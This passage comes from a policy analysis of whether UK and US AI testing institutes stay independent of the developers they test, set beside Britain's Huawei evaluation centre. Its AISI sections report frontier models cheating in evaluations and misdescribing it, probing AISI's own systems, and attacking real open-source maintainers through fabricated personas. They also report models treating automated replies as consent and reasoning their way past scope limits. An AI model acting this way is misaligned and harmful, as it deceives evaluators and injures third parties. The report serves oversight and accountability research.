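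Outsiders also cannot use these results to check whether AISI favours its home developer, Google DeepMind. The published charts would look the same whether the company's models were among the best protected in the Trends Report or among those vulnerable to basic jailbreaks.

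## British findings on named American models in 2026

AISI published five reports on named models from OpenAI and Anthropic between July and December 2026, most of them unflattering, though it still publishes some results without naming the models. These reports are the strongest evidence against the idea that AISI's dependence on the two companies has silenced it. Four are about models that broke the rules of a test, and the fifth measures how well OpenAI's models can break into a company network.

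AISI had named American models before, as in *Investigating models for misalignment*, which covers three versions of Claude. But several of the 2026 reports also compare rival companies' models, which AISI had been careful not to do in its Trends Report.

### Five models that cheated

The first report, in July, was AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It defines cheating as breaking a task's rules, or going outside its scope, to reach the goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to permit. Cheating matters to testers because a model that finds the answer online, for example, looks more capable than it is.

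AISI looked for cheating in its hacking tasks, in which a model has to find a "flag" (a string of letters and numbers) hidden in a simulated system. The rules allow hacking, but only within a set area. A separate language model read the record of every run and flagged any cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and used examples that people had found to estimate how much cheating it missed. It warns that the monitor may still miss some cases, so the rates are minimums. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives them for 475 runs of each model:

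| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

OpenAI's models tried to cheat in about 13% of their runs and Anthropic's in about 8%. This gap is probably not due to chance, though the differences between models from the same company could easily be. Readers could not have compared the companies if the models had been anonymised as "Model A" and "Model B". AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks a company's training methods matter more.

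Asking the models about the cheating afterwards didn't help much, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning wasn't a reliable guide either, because they often cheated without mentioning it there. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

AISI has an interest in the subject because successful cheating would undermine its own published scores. It says that it reviews transcripts by hand and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports, though outsiders have to rely on its word for this.

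AISI does not name the model in the post's most alarming episode or say why it left the name out. AISI had accidentally made one task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt failed but set off a security alert.

### Agents that attacked real people

A few days later, agents in another AISI test targeted people who were not involved in it. AISI published its *Incident Report* on 4 August, a week after its security team noticed strange traffic leaving its systems.

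AISI had been comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block misuse.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, so the number of runs is a better guide to how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models, which AISI does not name in the post, took none in their combined 44 runs.

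The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

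AISI also reported its own mistakes. Nobody monitored the test as it ran or told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going out of bounds. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because the agent sometimes went out of bounds even when it had everything it needed. The iTnews article *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute then scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour.

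These circumstances make the report weaker evidence of independence than it first appears. AISI had to tell GitHub, which hosts the project, and the people its agents had contacted, so it could hardly have kept the incident secret. OpenAI had itself disclosed something similar on 21 July, and Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own on 30 July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) mentions a second testing organisation that came forward on the same day as AISI. Still, AISI published a count for each model, when it could have described the incident without identifying them, as it had done with the unsolvable task in July.

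AISI stresses that the public can't get these models in the form it tested. This caveat matters less for Mythos 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol, because Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited organisations. iTnews notes that Mythos 5 comes without the classifiers built into Fable 5, the version on general sale.

### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated world

AISI couldn't safely repeat the incident with real strangers, so it built a test in which another language model simulates the outside world, including GitHub and its users. AISI ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release on 3 September, and published the results on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

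For the technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. In a typical scenario, the model gets a difficult hacking exercise, a list of permitted targets, a summary of earlier attempts that all failed, and internet access that someone seems to have left on by accident. As in July, AISI switched off the cyber safeguards.

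Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. These rates would probably have been higher with more time, because some runs ended while the model was still struggling to create a fake account.

Souly and colleagues also took the ten scenarios in which Astra had attempted delivery most often in early testing, and added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Runs with an attempted delivery fell from 26 out of 50 to 4 out of 49. This makes the headline result less frightening, though it is a little worrying that a direct rule didn't bring the number to zero.

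In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked permission for a specific action in 82% of runs, which neither of the older models ever did. It always got the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as consent. A human operator might have said no, but Astra sometimes went ahead even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

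The main caveat is what AISI calls simulation awareness. A model that has worked out that its victims are fictional may attack them for that reason, so the attack reveals less about what it would do to real people. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain some of Astra's attacks, but argue that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the world was real, and that Astra's evidence of fakery was sometimes wrong. In one case, Astra called a string suspicious for having 63 characters, when the string had the correct 64.

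AISI's next paper, in October, suggests that the problem is serious. Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The jump from 6% to 29% may therefore be partly due to Astra being better at spotting a simulation. The comparison between the two models is less certain than the finding that Astra often ignored the limits of its task.

### Why Mythos 5 carried on

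The August report did not establish whether Mythos 5 believed that the maintainer was a character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it what it thought of the attack.

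After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. They point out that such an order would normally come from the user or developer rather than a summary, so these three runs don't show that Mythos 5 would disobey its user.

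When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for doubting it. It treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign of a trap, although many real programmers use them. Some answers cited the date, 2026, as a reason for doubt, although it was correct. The researchers sorted these arguments into 15 types, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training that rewards finishing the task caused it. They say the evidence for this cause is indirect, because AISI doesn't know enough about how Anthropic trained the model.

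Järviniemi and colleagues also ran the 100 simulated scenarios on eight models, to see whether the incident was a one-off:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery of malicious code |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Every Claude model newer than Mythos 5 did far better, but AISI does not conclude that this is a success. The newer models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment (whether they pursue the goals people intend), and models that suspect this tend to behave well. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. If AISI had wanted to please Anthropic, it could easily have led with the improvement and put this doubt in an appendix.

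Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs, so its 8% in the table may be too low. AISI also used Opus 5 to simulate the outside world and to classify every model's results, including its own. The study doesn't list this among its limitations. It didn't necessarily bias the results, but OpenAI could reasonably ask why a competitor's product helped judge its models.

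### Zero Energy

The last of the five reports is about what models can do rather than whether they obey. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI then built harder simulated networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers planted no route in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

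The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. Thesis9 rightly concludes that the test doesn't show that someone with the public version could break into a real company, though GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the network wasn't trivial to attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

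It is less clear that a result like this hurts OpenAI. A government has in effect certified that the company's model is extremely good at a difficult task, and firms that defend networks will pay for that skill. The finding also agrees with what OpenAI had already announced. Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that it scored perfectly on ExploitBench. Zero Energy may alarm the public, but it is poor evidence that AISI is willing to contradict a developer. The reports on Astra's and Mythos 5's behaviour are better evidence, because they describe agents deceiving strangers, which no company would advertise.

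All of the tests of GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5 and the Zero Energy network ran with safeguards off, so they do not show how long an expert would need to get past a named product's safeguards. AISI published that measurement for the anonymous Models A and B. For named products, the public still depends largely on the companies' system cards.

### Timing and the developers' part in the text

All five are named findings, with numbers and an account of the method, and all state the models' faults or dangers plainly. They differ more in their timing:

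| Publication | Date in 2026 | Tests before release? | Time from release to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating study | July | Not stated | Varies by model |
| Incident report | 4 August | No (Mythos 5) | About 8 weeks (Mythos 5) |
| GPT-6 Astra report | 28 September | Yes | 25 days |
| Mythos 5 investigation | 23 October | No (Mythos 5) | About 19 weeks (Mythos 5) |
| Zero Energy | 1 December | Unclear | About 2 weeks (GPT-6.2 Astra), 13 weeks (GPT-6 Astra) |

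The abstract of AISI's technical report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives no test dates, so it doesn't show whether AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra before customers did.

The Astra report came out 25 days after the model, but the public already had results from an early version of the test, which OpenAI had included in its system card on release day. AISI seems to have used the time to improve the test. Astra had detected flaws in the first version of the simulation, and Souly and colleagues describe several changes they made to fix them.

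There is no sign that a developer approved any of the texts. AISI doesn't mention a company review in the cheating study, the incident post or the Astra report, although it may have shown the companies drafts as a courtesy. It worked most closely with a developer in the Mythos 5 investigation. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they and Anthropic shared their findings with each other and agreed which researchers could read the unredacted transcripts. This would have given Anthropic plenty of chances to argue for milder wording. But AISI also arranged to give the transcripts to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for a separate review, so METR would be well placed to notice if AISI had softened its account.

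### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

Neither company publicly disputed the account of the July incident. OpenAI confirmed it, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 "took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet". Anthropic adds that the model was running without cyber safeguards and that AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Both points are true and come from AISI's own report, though they also remind the reader that AISI ran the test.

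Anthropic had already found, much as AISI did, that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated. That finding came from a study of separate incidents in Anthropic's own testing, in which the company wrote that it planned to assess the British transcripts too. It had published that analysis by the time the AISI investigation appeared. A developer has little reason to punish a government tester for mentioning a fault they agree on.

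OpenAI and AISI differed more over Astra. In a safety overview of the model, OpenAI wrote that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. AISI had found that Astra was almost five times as likely as Sol to attempt one very serious violation. Both can be right, because OpenAI was summarising many tests, while AISI had built one to tempt the model in a particular way. Even so, less than four weeks after OpenAI launched a flagship product, AISI published a result that appears to conflict with the company's own description of it.

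On 9 September OpenAI revised the alignment section of Astra's system card to say that observing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The AISI results may have contributed to the change, but OpenAI was also clarifying how it had designed its tests.

### Whether the companies cut AISI's access

Weeks after the August incident report, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. The model's restriction to American organisations and the White House's request that American officials test new models first are both likelier reasons than retaliation for the report. The refusal is the only event since August that could be a sign of AISI losing access because it published frank findings.

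AISI's later tests, however, suggest that both companies were cooperating with it. By October it had run Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, both released in September, with their cyber classifiers off and with access to their full written reasoning. Ordinary customers don't get that, so Anthropic must have been cooperating at some point after the incident report. OpenAI seems to have given AISI more access over time. AISI could not analyse GPT-5.5's reasoning in the July cheating study because it lacked full access to it, but it had full access in the October investigation. In December, two months after the critical report on Astra, AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards off.

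This evidence has limits. None of the five reports shows that AISI had pre-release access to an Anthropic model after August, and such access is more valuable than access after release. Both companies had also had embarrassing incidents that summer and may have wanted a credible outsider to help explain them, so this was an unusually easy time for AISI to be frank. And published reports can't show whether AISI softened or dropped a finding to keep a company's cooperation.

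### The gap where Google DeepMind should be

None of these five publications gives a result for a named Google model. The cheating study covers three OpenAI models and two from Anthropic. All eight models in the October comparison and the three that AISI tried on Zero Energy come from the same two companies. Readers can't tell whether the five models that AISI didn't name in its incident post included a Gemini model. A frank report on a Gemini model would be a good test of whether AISI is as hard on Google DeepMind, its only home developer, as on OpenAI and Anthropic.

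In their discussion of similar incidents, Järviniemi and colleagues cite a September news report in which Google said that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. They use the report as evidence that the problem affects several developers, but they did not test a Google model.

Favouritism is one possible explanation, but there are more innocent ones. The July incident involved Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so AISI naturally began with related models. The October study also needed each model's full written reasoning and a version without classifiers, which Google may not have supplied. A general lack of access is less plausible, since Google DeepMind gave AISI early access to Gemini 3 and has a research agreement with the institute. AISI says it expects to test other developers' frontier models on Zero Energy, and Google's would be an obvious choice.

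## Britain's Huawei testing centre and its published reports

AISI relies on companies to share their models, but an earlier British testing body depended far more on the company it tested. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to look for security flaws in the Chinese company's telecoms equipment. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff. Public reports based on the centre's work still described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering.

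### Why Huawei paid for its own inspectors

In 2003 BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone network, told officials that Huawei wanted to supply part of a £10 billion upgrade. BT signed a contract with Huawei in 2005. Officials did not tell ministers until 2006 about the security risk, which was that the Chinese state might use weaknesses in the equipment to intercept or disrupt calls and data. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, in *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), reports that officials had known the government could intervene but feared how intervening would affect trade, public money and diplomacy.

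At first BT managed the risk itself, with help from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013) describes the centre as a way to extend the same protection to other operators after Huawei won contracts with them. The government proposed the centre and Huawei agreed to fund it. The committee thought Huawei had a strong commercial motive, since it could point to its openness in Britain when other governments doubted it.

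In January 2013 the centre had 22 staff, all British. They needed security clearance, which gave GCHQ a veto over hiring. The director, a former deputy director at GCHQ, controlled the centre's budget and appointments. GCHQ told the committee it preferred the staff to be Huawei employees, because employees could use the company's internal database of faults and had more influence over its engineers than outside contractors would.

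The centre's staff were on Huawei's payroll but did not get all the code they needed. Huawei did not begin releasing both product code and the underlying platform code until March 2012, 16 months after the centre opened. GCHQ acknowledged that this had been a "major issue". Operators did not have to use the centre, and only three of the five that bought Huawei equipment did.

### The committee's criticism and the Oversight Board

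The committee had assumed that Huawei funded the centre and GCHQ ran it. When it learned otherwise, it called the arrangement "self-policing" and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff. It accepted that insiders might help Huawei write better software, but saw no reason to think they would give extra protection against deliberately planted weaknesses. If GCHQ could not take over the staff, the committee wanted it at least to supervise and audit the centre, and wanted the government to have a say in choosing the staff.

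The government adopted something close to this fallback. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by Kim Darroch, then the UK's National Security Adviser, concluded that the centre's staff should remain Huawei employees. Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access for anyone outside the company. Darroch also thought taxpayers might face commercial risks if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its customers. But the review recommended that GCHQ lead the appointment of senior staff and that a new Oversight Board check the centre's work and independence.

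The Board first met in 2014. Its terms of reference appear in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018). The chair was Ciaran Martin, head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and the deputy chair was a Huawei executive from China. Other members came from government departments, BT and Vodafone. Four of the 11 members, including the head of the centre, worked for Huawei. The Board tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed.

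Two yearly checks supported the Board. Security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young, paid by the government, examined whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre, and the NCSC reviewed the staff's technical competence. From 2019 the NCSC also wrote the technical section of the public annual report, which described the flaws Huawei's employees had found.

The Board had to report every year to the National Security Adviser, who decided who else would see the report. The terms of reference did not require publication, but the reports came out each year from 2015. The early reports were mild. The Register's *Huawei networking kit gets the green light from Blighty's spooks* (2015) describes the first as a clean bill of health. The UK Government's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) summarises the third as finding that risks to national security had been "sufficiently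 mitigated".

### Limited assurance in 2018

In July 2018 the Board said it could give "only limited assurance" that this was still true, mainly because nobody could show that the code the centre inspected was the code running in British networks.

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A build process then turns it into a binary, the version that a machine runs. The centre inspected source code, but the operators installed binaries. To confirm that those binaries came from the code it had inspected, the centre needed to build the code itself and get a binary equivalent to Huawei's. If its staff inspected a file and correctly found it safe, but Huawei's build process used an older copy with a known flaw, the equipment would still be vulnerable.

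Huawei's builds were not repeatable. The company and the centre tried to fix this for four products, but had rebuilt only one by the time of the report. No operator was using that version, and eight months later the Board reported that no operator could use it, because it depended on other software versions that their networks lacked.

Although the centre's staff were Huawei employees, Huawei's headquarters had also been sending them only part of its source code. Headquarters re-sent everything by December 2017, and every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

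The Board was also concerned about software from outside suppliers. Some of it was critical to security and would lose its supplier's support in 2020, but Huawei planned to keep the products containing it in service for longer. The NCSC blamed Huawei's engineering for these problems and praised the centre's staff.

### "No material progress" in 2019

The next report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), was much more severe. The law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), called it the most detailed public account of security concerns about Huawei that any national government had produced. The centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and told operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues.

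The centre checked whether Huawei was improving by comparing two major versions of the software for a 4G base station, which connects phones to the network. One test looked at how Huawei used OpenSSL, a free component that encrypts traffic. A well-run product would normally contain one up-to-date copy.

| OpenSSL in the base station software | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70 | 6 |
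| Different versions among the full copies | 4 | 2 |
| Partial copies | 304 | 17 |

This was a big improvement, but the later software still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

The centre also examined how the software on one public-facing circuit board copied data in memory. Unsafe copying functions don't check that the data fits into the space available, and an attacker may be able to exploit the overflow to take control. About 11% of the direct calls to one common family of functions used unsafe versions, as did 22% of calls to another. In places Huawei's programmers had called a function with "safe" in its name, but an instruction elsewhere in the code replaced it with the unsafe one. The Board concluded that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice".

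Some of these problems were old. British officials had first demanded in 2010 that Huawei keep proper track of its code and build tools. In 2016 the centre described many of the failings in a report for the NCSC, and Huawei rejected the findings. The Board still didn't give a blunt public verdict straight away. Its 2017 report reached a mild conclusion, although it did disclose the incomplete code and the failed rebuilds. Later work on repeatable builds showed how widespread the problems were.

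In September 2018 the Board asked Huawei for a plan to repair just one product, the base station. Huawei missed the first deadline, in October, and got another week. The plan mostly described how Huawei's processes were meant to work. Huawei had four more weeks to improve it, but the NCSC again saw no real progress. The Board found "no material progress" on the issues it had raised in 2018.

Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to transform its software engineering. The Board welcomed the money but called it "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities".

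In a public statement, Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said the report showed that "Huawei's equipment has no backdoors" (Huawei, 2019). The report does not go that far. The NCSC said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects it found, but it could hardly rule out a backdoor in equipment whose code it couldn't match to the code its experts had read.

### How far the findings led to Huawei's removal

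On 14 July 2020 the government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. The order of events suggests that this decision did not result from the centre's reports.

The government had published its policy on higher-risk suppliers in January 2020, ten months after the Board's most damaging report. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* explains that the policy set out how operators should use such suppliers and, for Huawei, relied on the centre's continued work. In May the United States tightened its export rules, limiting Huawei's use of American technology in making its products. The July decision followed an NCSC review of that change. Computer Weekly's *NCSC sees no significant improvement in Huawei's overall security practices* gives the same sequence.

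The findings about Huawei's engineering were public in both January and July, so they can't explain why the policy changed in between. But they did make the effects of the sanctions harder to manage. The NCSC could manage the risks of Huawei's existing equipment because, "thanks largely to the work of HCSEC", it knew the defects fairly well. Huawei would now have to replace American components with others that nobody in Britain had tested, and the NCSC doubted that it could give enough assurance about some of the resulting products. It might have trusted a supplier with a sound engineering record more readily.

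The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) says the board had "no input" into the decision, which is understandable because Huawei executives sat on it. The NCSC still considered the centre the best way to manage the risk, and described its discoveries as "an indication of the model working properly". Frank reports therefore helped to justify the NCSC's policy of supervising Huawei, because they showed that Britain understood the risk.

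The United States put Huawei's British company on a trade blacklist in 2019. The centre was part of that company, so it had trouble getting some testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list.

### The last public reports

The 2020 report describes serious flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them in Britain but introduced another major fault in the process, and the NCSC made it rewrite the code. By then the centre had confirmed that eight builds matched the code it had inspected, but the NCSC doubted that Huawei could keep this up because each match still required a special project.

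The centre normally tells the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei about a flaw at the same time. If a flaw matters nationally, the centre may keep the full details from Huawei while British operators protect themselves, as happened in 2019. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, learned of the American and British institutes' findings long before their customers did.

The 2021 report was more favourable. It called the progress on replacing the unsupported operating system "remarkable" given the pandemic. Only a quarter of the affected circuit boards still had to be dealt with. But the report found "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software.

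This was the seventh annual report and apparently the last one the public saw. According to a Telegraph article cited in Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, Nadine Dorries, then Culture Secretary, decided in 2021 not to publish any more. The government did not comment, and it was unclear whether the Board was still writing reports. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* relies on the same article, so the evidence for Dorries's role comes from one newspaper.

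Ministers may have thought the reports less useful once Huawei was being removed from 5G, although its equipment remained in other parts of British networks and the government had said that keeping it there depended on the centre's work. The Board's duty to report to the National Security Adviser did not ensure that the reports stayed public.

### How the scheme compares with AI testing

| | Huawei centre | AISI | CAISI |
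|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the testing | Huawei | British taxpayers | American taxpayers |
| Access to closed products | Written agreement with Huawei | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Who supervises | A board with a GCHQ chair | A minister's department | NIST and the Commerce Department |
| Routine report on a named company | Every year, to the National Security Adviser | None required in its published mandate | None required in its published mandate |
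| Companies that cooperate | Foreign | Mostly foreign | Domestic |

Formally, the centre was the least independent of the three, and its dependence caused problems. In 2020 a contract matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre tested. That December, Huawei was late renewing the letter that gave the centre's director authority over money and hiring. The auditors and the Board reported these problems publicly, so outsiders could learn more about them than they can about negotiations between an AI institute and a developer.

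The case therefore suggests that an evaluator can be frank about a company it needs. But Huawei also needed the centre. Operators wanted its assurance before they bought equipment, and withdrawing from the scheme would have alarmed governments already suspicious of the company. An AI developer that turns AISI away loses some credibility and useful testing, but it can still sell its model in Britain.

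The government initially had limited power over Huawei. In 2011 the Cabinet Office told the committee that, after an attack, it could press operators to end their contracts, but only with firm evidence that China was responsible. The committee called this option "feeble at best". Ministers could intervene under a 1984 law, but would probably have had to compensate the operators. The committee also thought that only Huawei and Sweden's Ericsson could build a complete 4G network from their own equipment, so a ban would have been expensive. Parliament later gave ministers much clearer powers. Ofcom's *Monitoring direction under s.105Z12 of the Communications Act 2003* records that in October 2022 the government designated Huawei and sent directions about its equipment to 35 telecoms providers. The harshest reports came before Parliament granted those powers, so the threat of a legal ban can't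 fully explain them.

The annual schedule probably mattered too. The Oversight Board had to write a report every year, and although ministers could still block publication, a missing report was conspicuous enough for a newspaper to notice. AISI and CAISI can decide each time whether a finding deserves a public report, so an official who expects trouble can let the matter drop. Nobody outside can tell how many reports on American models CAISI might have written. Proposals to give AI institutes a reporting duty would need to cover publication as well.

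The division of labour may have helped too, because the people who needed Huawei's cooperation every day did not write the most damaging passages. At AISI, the researchers who work with a developer may also write the critical report, as they did in the Mythos 5 investigation.

The published reports clearly identify Huawei but are often vague about the products concerned. Operators received the details of the vulnerabilities, while the public mostly got totals and a few examples. The Board did not name the ageing operating system or its supplier. In an answer published by Parallel Parliament, the government refused to say which 5G equipment the centre had evaluated, because the information was commercially sensitive.

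AI testers also face a version of the problem that limited assurance in 2018, because the model they test may differ from the one the public uses. An institute may test an early version, or one without its usual safeguards. CAISI could download GLM-5.2's weights, but it warned that Z.ai's own online service might behave differently.

### No matching reports on Huawei's rivals

Britain does not seem to have published equivalent reports on suppliers from allied countries, such as Ericsson, Finland's Nokia or the American company Cisco. Responding to the 2021 report, Huawei called itself "the only vendor to operate under a transparency centre", though it had an interest in saying so. Capacity Media quoted the response in *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*.

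GCHQ told the parliamentary committee that researchers find engineering flaws in every vendor's equipment, and noted that Cisco publishes a list of its own. Cisco's list is therefore developer-reported, much like the findings OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2025. The Cabinet Office said the centre aimed to reduce the risk of using Huawei to about the level of established manufacturers, "including large American suppliers". British officials thus used American equipment as the standard for Huawei, but did not publish a similar inspection of the American equipment.

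Britain had reasonable grounds for treating Huawei differently. It suspected China of state-sponsored hacking, and the committee worried about Huawei's links to the Chinese state. But the NCSC didn't attribute the defects to the state. They came from ordinary bad engineering, which a company from any country can produce and any attacker can exploit. A comparison with Ericsson's engineering would have helped readers.

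Without comparable reports on other suppliers, readers can't tell whether Huawei's software was worse than its rivals' or just better inspected. They also can't tell whether the same structure would have produced such frank reports about a British or American supplier. This doesn't make the findings about Huawei wrong, because the Board judged the company against good industry practice and Huawei's own coding rules, and Huawei accepted the criticism.

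The HCSEC Oversight Board expected a new telecoms security law to raise standards for every vendor, so that basic faults would not be "endemic in any vendor's products". The law would apply the rules more evenly, but the Board did not say that anyone would publish tests of the other vendors' equipment.

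## Laws and legislative pressure to publish test results

No law in Britain or the United States requires AISI or CAISI to publish any test results. People in both countries can request government records, and legislators in both have asked for more openness, but officials decide what to publish. Several proposals in Congress would give CAISI a statutory basis. The bill that has advanced furthest would leave publication optional and let developers block the release of anything they had given the centre.

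### American records law

The Commerce Department sets CAISI's tasks and can change them. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to the centre. Congress has never given the centre a legal duty to tell the public what it finds.

Anyone can request CAISI's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act has exemptions that cover much of the centre's work:

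- Exemption 1 protects properly classified material, which could include results from the classified cyber tests that the June executive order set up.
- Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else.
- Exemption 5 protects drafts and internal advice, so a report that officials never approved may be out of reach because it is still a draft.

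Exemption 4 easily covers the design of a company's safeguards. A success rate that CAISI measured is a harder case, because the government produced the figure rather than obtaining it from the company. The company could argue that the figure reveals something about a confidential product, though that argument is weaker after the product's release. A requester might have to sue to settle the point, and the model could be obsolete by the time a judge ruled.

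A dispute over the White House's AI testing framework shows that requesting a government document can achieve little, even when the document is not classified. Hale (2026) reported on 3 September, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, that the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the undisclosed text. The two sides reached an agreement that month. The Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to produce key documents later, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

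### The deleted ban on political interference

The Commerce Department's scientific integrity policy of January 2025 included a promise that findings "are not suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". A revision dated 19 August 2026 dropped this wording, along with bans on interfering in data collection and analysis without scientific justification, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026). The new version defines scientific integrity in similar terms but no longer lists protection from inappropriate influence among its hallmarks. Nancy Potok, a former deputy director of the Census Bureau, told NPR that the change "eliminates the guardrails against political interference".

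The policy applies to every agency in the department, including CAISI, but the change probably had little to do with AI. It came a day after the Census Bureau issued a disputed report on voting by non-citizens, and a former director of the bureau thought the department might have been changing its policy to match what it had just done.

The deletion can't explain the halt to CAISI's publications either, since the White House reportedly ordered the halt in June, when the ban was still in force. Officials could have argued that the halt served national security and not politics, but a CAISI scientist who disagreed could at least have cited the rule in a complaint. Anyone complaining about a similar order now would have a weaker text to cite, and NPR reports that the revision also changes how the department investigates alleged violations.

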